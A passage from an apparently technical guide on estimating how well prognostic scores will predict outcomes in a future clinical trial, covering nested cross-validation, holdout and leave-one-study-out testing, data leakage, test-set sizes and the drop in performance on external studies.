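4. Use the inner predictions to choose the best version. If the model is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, use them to set each model's weight.
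5. Repeat the imputation, feature selection and training with the chosen version or weights on all the patients outside the outer fold.
6. Apply the result once to the patients in the outer fold and store the predictions.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each of the other outer folds.
8. Compute the correlation between stored predictions and outcomes within each outer fold, and average over the folds.
9. Build the final model by running steps 2 to 5 on all the development patients.

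With 50 candidate versions and five folds in each layer, the evaluation takes 1,255 model fits, and building the final model takes another 251. The planner can use the stored predictions to calculate a correlation, and can also estimate the incremental variance reduction by regressing the outcome on the trial's usual covariates with and without the score.

In nested cross-validation, the outer patients don't influence any decision about the model that predicts them, provided the developers make all those decisions inside the loop. If the developers run the whole procedure, find the result disappointing, add a covariate and run it again, they are choosing among versions by their scores on the outer folds. Cawley and Talbot describe the same problem in "preliminary" studies, where researchers choose settings interactively with all the data before the formal evaluation.

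Varma and Simon tested a nested procedure on their simulated data, leaving out one sample at a time in the outer loop. For shrunken centroids on data with no signal, it gave an average error of 54.2%, against a true 50%. When they made 10 of the 6,000 genes informative, it gave 35.3% for the support vector machine, against a true 32.0%. Nesting removed the optimism and left a smaller bias towards overestimating the error. Varma and Simon attribute this bias to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot explain the result on data with no signal, where a classifier is wrong half the time however many samples it is trained on. A likelier cause is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves that sample's class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the other class. The same distortion gives a useless model a correlation of −1 under leave-one-out cross-validation.

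### A score for the procedure, not the model

Nested cross-validation evaluates a procedure for building models. In the example with five outer folds, step 5 produces five models, which may have different settings, covariates and weights, and the developers discard them all. The model that goes into the trial comes from step 9 and has made no predictions for patients outside its training data. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that ordinary cross-validation also estimates the error of the algorithm for building the model, and that once the algorithm has used all the data, none are left to test the particular model it produced.

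According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Varma and Simon's nested procedure is the same as one Stone had already described, called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Stone had separated choosing a model from assessing it, but researchers continued to report the best score from model selection as if it were an assessment of the chosen model.

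The super learner, a popular way to build prognostic scores, makes the confusion easy because cross-validation is part of the method. Williamson, King and Huang (2025) explain how it works in *Practical Considerations for Variable Screening in the Super Learner*. The developer supplies a library of candidate methods, such as linear regression, random forests and boosted trees. The algorithm cross-validates each one, then either keeps the best (the discrete super learner) or finds the weighted average of their predictions with the smallest cross-validated error. In large samples, theory guarantees that the result predicts about as well as the best choice anyone could have made with perfect knowledge. That guarantee applies to the choice, and the cross-validated error of the winning candidate or combination is still optimistic, like any other winning score, because the algorithm chose the winner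 by minimising that error. A super learner carries out steps 2 to 5 of the nine steps.

Williamson and colleagues therefore place the whole super learner inside an outer cross-validation to estimate its performance. In one application, they predicted how strongly an antibody neutralises HIV, using 611 viruses and more than 800 features. A super learner with several methods for screening out uninformative features explained 39% of the variance, compared with 33% for the lasso, a linear regression that drops weak covariates. Because the screening used the outcomes, it had to be repeated within each fold like any other part of training.

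### How much nesting changes the result

Ternès, Rotolo and Michiels (2017), in *Robust estimation of the expected survival probabilities from high-dimensional Cox models*, compared nested cross-validation with a test on fresh data. They simulated trials of 1,500 patients, each with 500 biomarkers and a survival outcome, and built a model with a penalised regression that keeps only some of the biomarkers. Fivefold cross-validation set the strength of the penalty. They measured performance with the C-statistic, a counterpart of the AUC that reflects how well a model predicts which of two patients has the event first, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. They repeated each scenario 250 times and tested every model on a newly simulated dataset.

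| Scenario | Single cross-validation | Double cross-validation | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real signal | 0.636 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| 20 prognostic biomarkers | 0.717 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 15 biomarkers that modify the treatment's effect | 0.726 | 0.570 | 0.571 |

With no signal at all, the single cross-validation figure would have made the model look moderately useful. The C-statistic from double cross-validation was within 0.002 of the value in fresh data in all three scenarios. But the first column overstates the bias from leaving out the outer folds, because Ternès and colleagues used single cross-validation only to set the penalty, then computed the C-statistic on the patients used to train the model. The 0.636 therefore reflects ordinary overfitting as well as selection optimism. Reporting the score from the held-out inner folds would have given a smaller bias.

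The method was also applied to a real trial of 1,574 patients with early breast cancer and measurements of 462 genes, and it produced a model with 126 variables. The model's C-statistic was 0.80 by single cross-validation and 0.67 by double cross-validation. A measure of how well the model identified patients who benefit from the drug trastuzumab fell further, from 0.23 to 0.02.

The objection to nesting is that it takes a lot of computation and often changes nothing. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested this on 115 real datasets with 12 classification algorithms. They split each dataset in half six times. On one half they chose an algorithm by both ordinary ("flat") and nested cross-validation, and on the other half they measured how well each choice performed. The two choices were usually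 the same or too close in accuracy for the difference to matter in practice, provided that the algorithms had few settings to tune. Similarly, *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, concludes that selection bias may be absent or negligible when developers compare only a few stable models.

Wainer and Cawley rightly point out that an optimistic score does no harm when choosing an algorithm if it is about equally optimistic for every candidate. A trial planner, however, puts the score itself into the sample-size formula, so the bias can matter. Wainer and Cawley accept that the flat (non-nested) score is biased upwards, and Cawley's earlier work with Talbot found a bias on every benchmark, even though only two settings were tuned. For a model with few settings and thousands of development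 patients, the bias may well be too small to affect the trial. A planner can only confirm that by running the nested version, and a few thousand extra model fits are a small burden compared with running a trial that is too small.

Researchers still often evaluate a model only after selecting its covariates. *AI-assisted 3D thoracic body composition analysis identifies candidate imaging markers* reports a survival model based on two chest-scan markers for older patients with lung cancer. The researchers chose the markers first, then ran fivefold cross-validation 100 times with the pair fixed. They acknowledge that the result describes the two-marker model, not the process of selecting the markers. The 100 repeats reduce the noise from random assignment to folds but cannot remove the selection bias, because every repeat uses markers chosen with data from all the patients.

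### How precise a cross-validated score is

A planner also has to know how far the estimate could be from the true performance. That can mean either the performance of the model at hand, trained on these particular patients, or the average performance of all the models that the same procedure would produce from different samples of the same size. Planners care about the model at hand, but Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that cross-validation is better at estimating the average.

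They prove this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise. The cross-validated error then depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed outcomes and the fitted line, while the model's true error on new patients depends on how far its estimated coefficients are from the correct ones. Since the residuals and the estimated coefficients are statistically independent, the cross-validated error provides no information about whether this sample produced a better or worse model than usual. In their simulations with logistic regression and with penalised regression, the cross-validated error and the true error were weakly related. The difference between this model's error and the procedure's average error matters most when there are many covariates relative to the number of patients. With many patients and few covariates, all the models the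 procedure could produce perform almost equally well.

Confidence intervals for cross-validated performance are usually too narrow. The usual approach estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of all n patients' prediction errors by √n, which assumes that the errors are independent. But patients in the same fold are predicted by the same model, and patients in different folds have helped to train each other's models. The errors are therefore usually positively correlated, which makes the true standard error larger than the calculated one.

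Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 patients and 1,000 covariates, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. In a plain linear regression with 20 covariates, the usual intervals were also unreliable until the sample reached about 400 patients.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the variance is possible from a single run of cross-validation, so a more careful calculation on the same folds does not help. Bates and colleagues instead hold out one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare its estimate with the error on the held-out fold. They average the squared difference over many random splits and subtract the part due to the held-out fold's small size. The remainder is the typical squared error of a cross-validated estimate.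 In a setting almost identical to the first example, this method reduced the misses from 28% to 13%.

Bates and colleagues also call their method nested cross-validation. It has an inner and an outer layer, but it measures the uncertainty of a score, whereas Varma and Simon's version removes the optimism that comes from tuning. Bates and colleagues' method removes that optimism only if the developers also do the tuning inside the folds. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) reports that the usual intervals are too narrow for survival models as well, and adapts the method of Bates and colleagues to the C-statistic. A correlation would need a similar adaptation, since it is not an average of one error per patient.

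Nested cross-validation with five folds and the recommended 200 repetitions takes 3,000 model fits for a single choice of settings (Cao and Stringer, 2026, *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*). Cao and Stringer derive a formula that gives the same interval from one fit. It applies to penalised regressions whose predictions are weighted sums of the observed outcomes, such as ridge regression and smoothing splines, so developers who use boosted trees or neural networks still have to run all the fits.

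This uncertainty also affects the planned size of the trial. Suppose that cross-validation on 300 patients gives a correlation of 0.45. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.54, which corresponds to a variance reduction of 13% to 29%. If the interval should be 1.6 times as wide, as in the example with 90 patients, the reduction could be 9% to 35%. The factor would probably be smaller for a prognostic model with a few dozen covariates, but even the usual interval allows a wide range of trial sizes.

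### Cross-fitting inside the target trial

Statisticians also split data into folds for a different purpose when they analyze the trial itself. Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler (2025), in *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation*, consider a sponsor with no trustworthy historical data. After the trial ends, the analyst trains a model on the trial's participants, predicts each participant's outcome and adds the prediction to the regression as a covariate. They show that this is a form of targeted maximum likelihood estimation, an established method that starts from a machine-learned prediction of the outcome and corrects it to remove bias from the estimate of the treatment effect.

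A flexible model that predicts outcomes for its own training participants fits the noise in those outcomes, which raises the type I error rate, as adjusting for too many covariates does. Cross-fitting prevents this by dividing the participants into folds and predicting each participant's outcome with a model trained on the other folds, as in steps 1 to 4 of ordinary cross-validation. The analyst then uses the predictions in the analysis and doesn't need to compute a performance score.

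Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler simulated trials of 200 participants with 4,000 historical patients. The precision of the within-trial approach was stable across scenarios, whereas the score trained on historical data lost precision when the historical patients differed from the trial's. In a second set of simulations, the treatment effect varied between patients and the historical dataset was ten times the size of the trial. The within-trial approach and standard targeted maximum likelihood had the highest power in trials of more than about 100 participants, and the historical score was as good or better in smaller trials.

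A sponsor cannot use cross-fitting to decide how many people to enrol, because the outcomes it relies on do not exist until the trial is over. It protects the validity of the analysis and may add precision, but the sponsor has to set the sample size on other grounds. The protocol can specify the library of candidate models but not the model itself, which it could specify with a historical score.

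### What nesting cannot repair

Nested cross-validation estimates how well a procedure predicts new patients from the same source as the development data. The outer folds are random samples of the development data, so they share its hospitals, entry criteria, measurement habits and standard of care. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction* states that the cross-validated error applies to future patients only if the relation between measurements and outcome stays the same. In the simulations by Ternès and colleagues, double cross-validation agreed almost perfectly with the fresh data because the fresh patients came from the same simulated population as the training patients.

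When the development data pool several studies, a nested cross-validation score can be technically correct and still useless for planning. Suppose the data combine two studies of equal size. The outcome has a standard deviation of 8 points within each study, but the average outcome is 8 points worse in one because its raters scored more harshly. A baseline measurement, such as a laboratory value recorded on a different scale in each study, reveals which study a patient was in. A model that predicts only the average of each patient's study then has a correlation of 0.45 with the outcome, which implies a variance reduction of 20%. Random folds contain patients from both studies, so nested cross-validation will report about 0.45 however carefully the developers repeat the tuning. In a target trial where all raters follow one scoring practice, the same model explains none of the variance. Developers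 can detect this particular failure by making each outer fold a whole study.

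## Holdout tests on unseen patients and unseen studies

A holdout test measures the correlation between score and outcome once, on patients whom the developers set aside before they began modelling. Unlike nested cross-validation, it tests the fitted model that will compute scores in the target trial. Its value to a planner depends on who the test patients are. A random tenth of the development patients has the same weakness as random folds, because these patients come from the same studies as the training patients, and the sponsor wants to know how well the model will predict in a future study.

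### Running the test once

1. Choose the test patients and write down why, before anyone explores the data, selects covariates or fills in missing values. Someone outside the modelling team keeps their outcomes.
2. Build and tune the model on the remaining patients, with any cross-validation confined to that group.
3. Freeze everything that turns a baseline record into a score: the weights, the settings, the rule for missing values and the code that prepares the inputs.
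4. Write down the analysis. A trial planner needs the correlation with its confidence interval, and the incremental variance reduction beyond the covariates that the protocol will list.
5. Compute a score for each test patient from baseline data and compare the scores with the outcomes, once.
6. Report the result, whatever it is.

Developers can break this procedure without noticing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count patients as development data if developers use those patients' results to decide when to stop training a neural network or which settings to keep, even if they call the patients a test set. They also warn that refitting a model on all the patients after the test produces a new, untested model.

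The sixth step is the hardest to follow. Suppose a team hopes for a correlation of 0.45 and gets 0.30. They add a covariate, retrain, test again and get 0.36. Some of the rise may be real, but the team has now used the test patients to choose the model, so the new figure is biased upward, like the best score from cross-validation.

Repeated looks at the test results do more damage when each result guides the next version of the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, shows that if the developers fix all their versions before the first look, the number of test patients they need for a given guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, but if they design each version after seeing the last result, it grows in proportion to the number of looks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrates overfitting to the holdout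 in an experiment where an analyst uses the same holdout to pick variables and then to test the classifier built on them. Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not help, because they too would use the same data for selection and testing. The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, reveals a holdout result only when it differs clearly from the training result, and adds random noise to it. The noise makes the result less precise, which is a serious drawback when the test set has only a few hundred patients.

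These guarantees describe the worst case, and reusing a test set has sometimes done less harm in practice. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), researchers who built new test sets for the public image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 found little or no overfitting from years of reuse, and models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. But those test sets hold 10,000 images or more, and sampling error that is negligible at that size is large with 200 patients. A common explanation for the lack of overfitting is that researchers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) weakens that explanation, because simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks inflated scores and produced false winners even under that kind of restriction.

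The planner can still use a disappointing result, either by entering 0.30 in the sample-size formula or by keeping the trial at its full size and taking whatever power the score adds. If the developers want to try again, they need to test on different patients.

### Random patients, later patients and whole studies

The choice of test patients determines what the result can support.

| Test patients | What they share with the training patients | What the result describes |
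|---|---|---|
| Random patients | Study, sites, raters, protocol and period | More patients from the same studies |
| Later patients of the same studies | Study, sites and protocol | The same studies, continued |
| Whole studies | The disease, and whatever all the available studies have in common | A new study of a similar kind |

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against randomly splitting a dataset into training and test patients in most cases, although many researchers regard this as a strength. Splitting leaves fewer patients for training and often too few for testing, and a researcher can keep re-splitting until the result looks good. The two parts also come from one source, so they are not independent datasets. To show how unstable models from small samples are, Collins and colleagues drew samples of 200 to 10,000 from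 a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a model with 14 predictors, ten of them noise. In the smallest samples, the model's C-statistic on its own training patients ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. They accept a random split as a practical choice when the dataset is very large and the model takes too long to refit.

A temporal split trains the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. Because the target trial will enrol its patients after the model is finished, this test can detect changes in diagnosis, care and scoring that a random split hides by mixing earlier and later patients. It adds little within a single trial, where late enrolees are assessed by the same raters at the same sites under the same protocol. It works better across trials, with the model trained on those that ended before a chosen date and tested on later ones. However,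 this leaves the most recent data, probably the most relevant, out of training.

Testing on whole held-out studies comes closest to the planner's situation, but it cannot detect a weakness that all the available studies share. If every past trial took place at academic hospitals in North America, no split of the data can test how the model performs in Eastern Europe.

### What patients of one study have in common

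*When and how to use data from randomised trials* (Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) lists how trial participants differ from other patients. Narrow eligibility rules exclude frail people and people with several diseases. Trials may run in specialist centres, where trained staff measure everything by a protocol. Participants may behave or report differently because they know they are in a study, and close monitoring can improve their outcomes. The paper is about models that doctors will use in everyday practice, but trials also differ from one another in these features.

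A flexible model can learn to identify which study a patient came from instead of learning the patient's prognosis. If one trial admitted only people whose memory had worsened in the past year, its participants will decline faster than others, and any feature that identifies them as members of that trial, even indirectly, will predict decline. For example, if a study never ordered a particular blood test, the result will be missing from all its records, and many models use missing values as predictors. Visit schedules and the background drugs in use at the time can also identify the study.

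Suppose the model in the previous section's two-study example recognises the study and also predicts outcomes within each study with a correlation of 0.35. The outcome's variance is 64 within studies and 16 between them. Calibrated predictions would explain 0.35² × 64 = 7.8 of the variance within studies and all 16 between them. That is 23.8 out of 80, which gives a pooled correlation of 0.55. A random holdout would give about the same correlation, so the planner would expect a variance reduction of 30%. The target trial is one study with one average, so the true reduction is 12%. Testers should therefore compute the correlation inside each test study, even when they have held out whole studies, because pooling the predictions would let the difference between study averages raise the correlation again.

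Keeping each patient on one side of the split is not enough to show that a model generalizes. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines classifiers that recognise Parkinson's disease from the way people walk, in data where site and diagnosis were confounded. The sites used the same equipment models, software, protocols and staff training, but still differed in a mixture of technical, demographic and clinical ways. The recommended check is how well site alone predicts the diagnosis on the same partitions. For a prognostic score, the equivalent is a model given only the study each patient belongs to. If its pooled correlation is close to the full model's, most of that correlation will be absent from the target trial.

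*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (Zhang, Do and Lee, 2026) divides a linear model's squared error in a new centre into three parts: error in the estimated coefficients, variation between centres, and variation between patients within a centre. Developers can reduce only the coefficient error. In one simulation, the variance between centres was 4 and the residual variance was 1, so no model could bring the error below 5. A regression that gives each centre its own average had an error of 5.90 when trained on 200 patients from 5 centres, and 5.21 when trained on 200 patients from 40 centres. Spreading the same number of patients over more centres reduced the coefficient error from about 0.90 to 0.21, which is a good reason to collect many studies and not only large ones.

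Differences between studies harm a trial less than this decomposition implies, because the trial's regression absorbs any constant shift in a new study's outcomes. They are harmful when a covariate's effect on the outcome varies from study to study, because this changes how the score orders patients within the trial.

### Leaving out one study at a time

Holding out one study tests the model under only one set of circumstances and excludes that study's patients from training. Leave-one-study-out testing uses every study for both training and testing. Debray et al. (2013), in *A framework for developing implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models*, trace the approach to Royston and colleagues, who called it internal-external cross-validation. The procedure has six steps when it includes tuning.

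1. Leave out one study, together with any other dataset that contains the same patients.
2. Among the remaining studies, leave out each in turn to score every candidate version of the model, and choose the version that predicts best across them.
3. Train the chosen version on all the remaining studies.
4. Apply it to the study from step 1 and compute the correlation within that study, using the patients who would meet the target trial's entry criteria.
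5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every other study.
6. Build the final model by running steps 2 and 3 on all the studies.

With eight studies and 50 candidate versions, the evaluation takes 2,808 model fits and the final model another 401. The procedure is nested cross-validation with studies in place of random folds. Developers who hold out whole studies in the outer layer but tune on random folds still get a fair estimate of performance, though usually for a worse model, because random inner folds favour versions that are good at recognising which study a patient came from.

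In *Enhancing Longitudinal Clinical Trial Efficiency with Digital Twins* (2024), Ross, Sabbaghi and colleagues at Unlearn.AI used a compromise between splitting by patient and splitting by study. They divided their development data into five folds and assigned each clinical trial whole to one of them, but spread the patients of the larger observational studies across all five, balanced by severity. They estimated the model's expected performance from the average and standard deviation over the five folds. This is a better guide to performance in a new trial than random folds, though the models that predicted the observational patients had still been trained on others from the same cohort. The scheme also has no outer layer of folds, so if the developers used these scores to choose among candidate models, the chosen model's score is somewhat optimistic.

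Leaving out each study in turn can also help developers decide how complex a model should be. In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues compared eight models for predicting heart failure in 871,687 people from 225 general practices. The simplest model ranked patients by risk about as well as the complex ones. Allowing for curved effects and interactions slightly improved one measure of calibration but made the ratio of observed to expected cases vary more between practices.

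Leaving out one study at a time works poorly when there are few studies or their sizes are very unequal. If one trial supplies half the patients, leaving it out tests a model much weaker than the final one. Debray et al. add that the study populations may differ too much to combine sensibly, in which case a model for the average population suits none of them.

### Reporting the spread between studies

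Leave-one-study-out testing gives one correlation per study, and the target trial will have its own. The average across studies is a poor guide to how far the trial's correlation may lie from the others. For example, *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) trains models on one study and tests them on each of the others. Its assessment of the models trained on the largest study changed considerably when the average covered only three of the test studies, so the result depended on which studies were available.

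A random-effects meta-analysis separates real differences between studies from sampling error. Because the sampling error of a correlation depends on its size, statisticians first transform each correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

whose sampling variance is about 1/(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. Suppose six left-out studies with 300 patients each give correlations of 0.52, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.21. The average z is 0.407, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.39. The variance of the six z-values is 0.0174, and sampling error accounts for 1/297, or 0.0034. The remaining 0.0141 is the estimated variance τ² of the true values between studies.

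The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.50. A planner should look instead at the prediction interval, which covers the true correlation in the next study:

z̄ ± t × √(τ² + v),

where z̄ is the average z, v is the variance of that average (0.0174/6 = 0.0029) and t is 2.57 for six studies. Transformed back, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.63. The average implies a variance reduction of 15%, but the next trial could see almost none or as much as 40%. With three studies t would be 4.30, and the interval would usually be too wide to plan with.

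Snell et al. (2015) also recommend estimating the probability that performance in a new population will be good enough. In the example, the next study's correlation has about a three in four chance of exceeding 0.30. All these figures assume that the target trial resembles the six studies at least as closely as they resemble each other. They also assume that the six results are independent, which is only roughly true because the models share most of their training data.

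### Choosing test patients who resemble the target trial

Part of the spread between studies comes from differences in their patients, and a planner can reduce it by testing on patients similar to those in the target trial. According to Unlearn.AI's handbook, in *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021*, the test patients should match the trial's inclusion criteria on the disease to be treated, its severity or stage at baseline, and any other characteristic that experts know or strongly suspect affects the outcome, such as age, time since the first symptoms or a biomarker. Under the handbook's approach, a correlation in this dataset below 90% of the training correlation is a reason for more caution. This check doesn't separate patient mismatch from overfitting, since a flexible model can overfit and fail it even if the test patients match the trial perfectly.

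Matching patients is not enough if the trial differs in other ways, and the handbook lists differences in standard of care and in the completeness of the data. Its claim that standards of care rarely change much in a short time seems too optimistic. Yang warns that historical controls can become outdated quickly when background therapy changes. In Alzheimer's disease, where much of the work on prognostic scores has been done, the US regulator approved the antibodies lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. A test study from before such a change cannot show how the score will perform after it.

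If the test study collected brain scans but the target trial will not, testers can delete the scans before computing the scores. The outcome also has to mean the same thing in both studies. Yang points out that a model built on data from patients who stayed on their assigned treatment cannot replace an analysis that counts everyone, including those who stopped or switched. The same is true of a test set. For a placebo-controlled trial, the placebo arm of an earlier trial is therefore usually a better test than a registry, although Pajouheshnia and colleagues consider the special conditions of trials a drawback when the model is meant for ordinary clinics.

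Ross and colleagues applied the matching rule to two finished trials. For the DHA trial, they selected historical patients over 50 with scores of 14 to 26 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognition. The model's correlation with ADAS-Cog 11 was 0.27 in these patients and 0.38 in the trial. For a second scale, which rates the severity of dementia, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.37. For a trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the motor neurons, they were 0.39 and 0.41. The matched estimate was close in two of the three comparisons but much too low for ADAS-Cog 11, where it implied a 7% reduction in sample size and the trial's correlation implied 14%. An estimate that is too low makes a trial larger than necessary. But the matched patients came from the modelling data, which would not count as a separate dataset under the handbook, and two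 trials are too few to show that the method is usually cautious.

### How test data reach the model

Even a well-chosen test set can mislead if some of its information reaches the developers' data.

People who finish a trial often continue into its extension, and some also appear in a registry or a pooled database, so a split by study can put the same person in both training and test data. Ross and colleagues faced this problem with PRO-ACT, a database of 11,675 patients from 26 ALS trials that does not record which trial each patient was in. They compared baseline and follow-up values, found all 513 participants of their target trial in the database and removed them. Without trial labels, cross-validation also cannot hold out whole studies, which limits what it can show about a new trial.

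*Processing before the split.* If researchers clean, scale and filter pooled data before setting aside the test patients, those patients influence the model's inputs. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect in 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets, with the same split and model in each pair. Selecting covariates on all the data raised the AUC on held-out cases by 1.9 percentage points on average. Replacing each category, such as a hospital, with the average outcome of everyone in it raised the AUC by 2.4 points, even though the categories were assigned at random. This increase was 5.9 points when each category held about two cases and 0.6 points when it held fifty. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised the AUC by 1.5 points, with a larger increase for random forests than for logistic regression. Scaling the covariates or filling in missing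 values with medians from all the data made almost no difference.

Sharma's ranking shows what to check first, but the splits were random, so training and test cases came from the same population. When the test data come from a different study, scaling on pooled data gives the model information about the new study's average and spread. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, notes that even processing that never uses the outcomes can bias cross-validation. It is safer to estimate every scaling constant and imputation rule on the training studies and apply it unchanged to the test study, which takes little extra work.

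A database may have filled in a "baseline" value from a later visit, or updated a diagnosis after the disease progressed. The score will then predict better in the test than in the trial, where the later information does not exist yet when patients are scored. Baygin and colleagues advise checking the date of every input.

Some developers now start from a language model or another large model that someone else trained on material they cannot inspect, which may include the test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 memorised many popular tables verbatim, so good results on those tables may reflect recall. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes testing for this by asking a model to complete records from a dataset and to tell real records from altered ones, then comparing its success with that of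 methods that cannot have seen the data. Verbatim recall is less likely for individual patient records from trials, because most are not on the open web. But published results are, and a pretrained model might recognise a famous trial from its entry criteria and draw on its published placebo-group results. Testing on a study that ended after the model's training data were collected avoids this problem.

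As a general check, Baygin and colleagues suggest shuffling the outcomes among patients and rerunning the whole pipeline. Performance should then fall to chance. With several studies, shuffling within each study is also worthwhile, because any pooled correlation that remains must come from differences between studies or from a leak.

### How many test patients

A correlation from a small test set is imprecise even if the test is otherwise sound. With 100 test patients and a measured correlation of 0.5, the z-transformation gives a z of 0.549 with a standard error of 1/√97, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.63. If a trial needs 400 participants without adjustment, adjusting for the model's prediction reduces that to 300 at a correlation of 0.5, but the number ranges from about 355 to 240 across the interval.

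| Test patients | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.5 | Participants needed instead of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 355 to 240 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 340 to 257 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 329 to 270 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 318 to 281 |

If the sponsor enrols 300 patients and the true correlation is 0.34, the trial has 73% power instead of 80%. These intervals treat the patients as a sample from the target trial's population, so they leave out variation between studies.

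The interval may also need to reflect the limited size of the development data, depending on what the planner is evaluating. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate the uncertainty from development and from validation. They draw thousands of versions of the model that are plausible given the development data and evaluate all of them on the test set. The variance of the results across versions is the uncertainty from development, and the average sampling variance is the uncertainty from validation. The two add up to the total.

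One study measured how much of the variance in a model's test results came from the development data. The model predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack, and was developed on 1,231 patients and tested on 1,717 from another region. The development data accounted for 12% of the total variance for the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities), 36% for the C-statistic and 78% for the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate. The C-statistic was 0.780, with an interval of 0.732 to 0.828 when the model was treated as fixed and 0.718 to 0.842 when the interval also allowed for variation in the development data.

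A sponsor who has frozen the model and will use it unchanged in the trial needs only the ordinary interval, because the trial will not use any other model that the same data might have produced. The wider interval matters if the developers retrain the model after the test, or if the correlation comes from leave-one-study-out testing, which does not test the final model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues did not examine the correlation, but it measures how well a score separates patients and is probably closer to the C-statistic than to the calibration slope. The precision of the estimated C-statistic depended much more on the size of the test set than on that of the development set.

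Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, observe that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. They recommend calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using rules of thumb, such as the older recommendation of several hundred outcome events. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) develops this approach for yes-or-no outcomes. For a continuous outcome, a trial planner can start the calculation from the lowest correlation that the plan could tolerate. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the test needs about 250 patients to keep the lower confidence limit at or above 0.40, and about 920 to keep it at or above 0.45. The placebo arm of the DHA trial had 164 patients. Reaching 920 would take about six arms of that size,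 each from a different study, so the calculation would also have to include the variation between studies.

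## How far performance falls from internal to external tests

In several fields of medicine, models tested on both data from their development source and outside data almost always perform worse on the outside data. The drop ranges from negligible to large enough to make the model useless. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* notes that an internal test can only assess performance in the same population. A planner who has only an internal figure therefore needs some idea of how much performance is likely to fall in a different population. Most of the evidence concerns models meant to guide doctors, and the studies report accuracy or C-statistics, so the planner also has to convert their results into variance reduction.

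### Five antipsychotic trials

The most direct comparison, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), used patient data from five schizophrenia trials funded by the drug company Janssen, each of which randomised patients to an antipsychotic or a placebo. One trial enrolled people in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one older adults and one teenagers. The analysis covered the 1,513 patients with a measurement after four weeks, between 99 and 481 per trial. All five trials scored symptoms on the same scale, the PANSS, and recorded similar information at baseline, so the models were easier to transfer between studies than most would be.

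For each trial, Chekroud and colleagues trained an elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and drops the weakest, to predict which patients would meet the standard criteria for remission. The 217 predictors included psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood tests, the assigned treatment, and interactions between treatment and the other predictors. They used tenfold cross-validation, repeated ten times, to choose the best of 400 combinations of the two settings that control the shrinkage. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which averages the proportions of remitting and non-remitting patients the model identifies correctly and is 0.50 for guessing.

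The group had reported an earlier version of the comparison in a conference abstract that used 125 predictors and a different outcome (a 25% reduction in the PANSS score).

| Test patients | Balanced accuracy, 2024 paper: average (range) | Balanced accuracy, earlier abstract: range |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.77) | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| A random half of the same trial | not included | 0.48 to 0.61 |
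| Same trial, tenfold cross-validation | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.67) | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Each of the other trials | 0.54 (0.48 to 0.61) | 0.51 to 0.54 (average for each model) |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 (0.50 to 0.58) | 0.49 to 0.59 |

In the 2024 paper, models trained on one trial predicted response in another better than chance in only 3 of 20 pairings. When each of the five trials was left out in turn and a model was trained on the other four, the model beat chance on two of the five. The pattern was the same with random forests and with other definitions of response.

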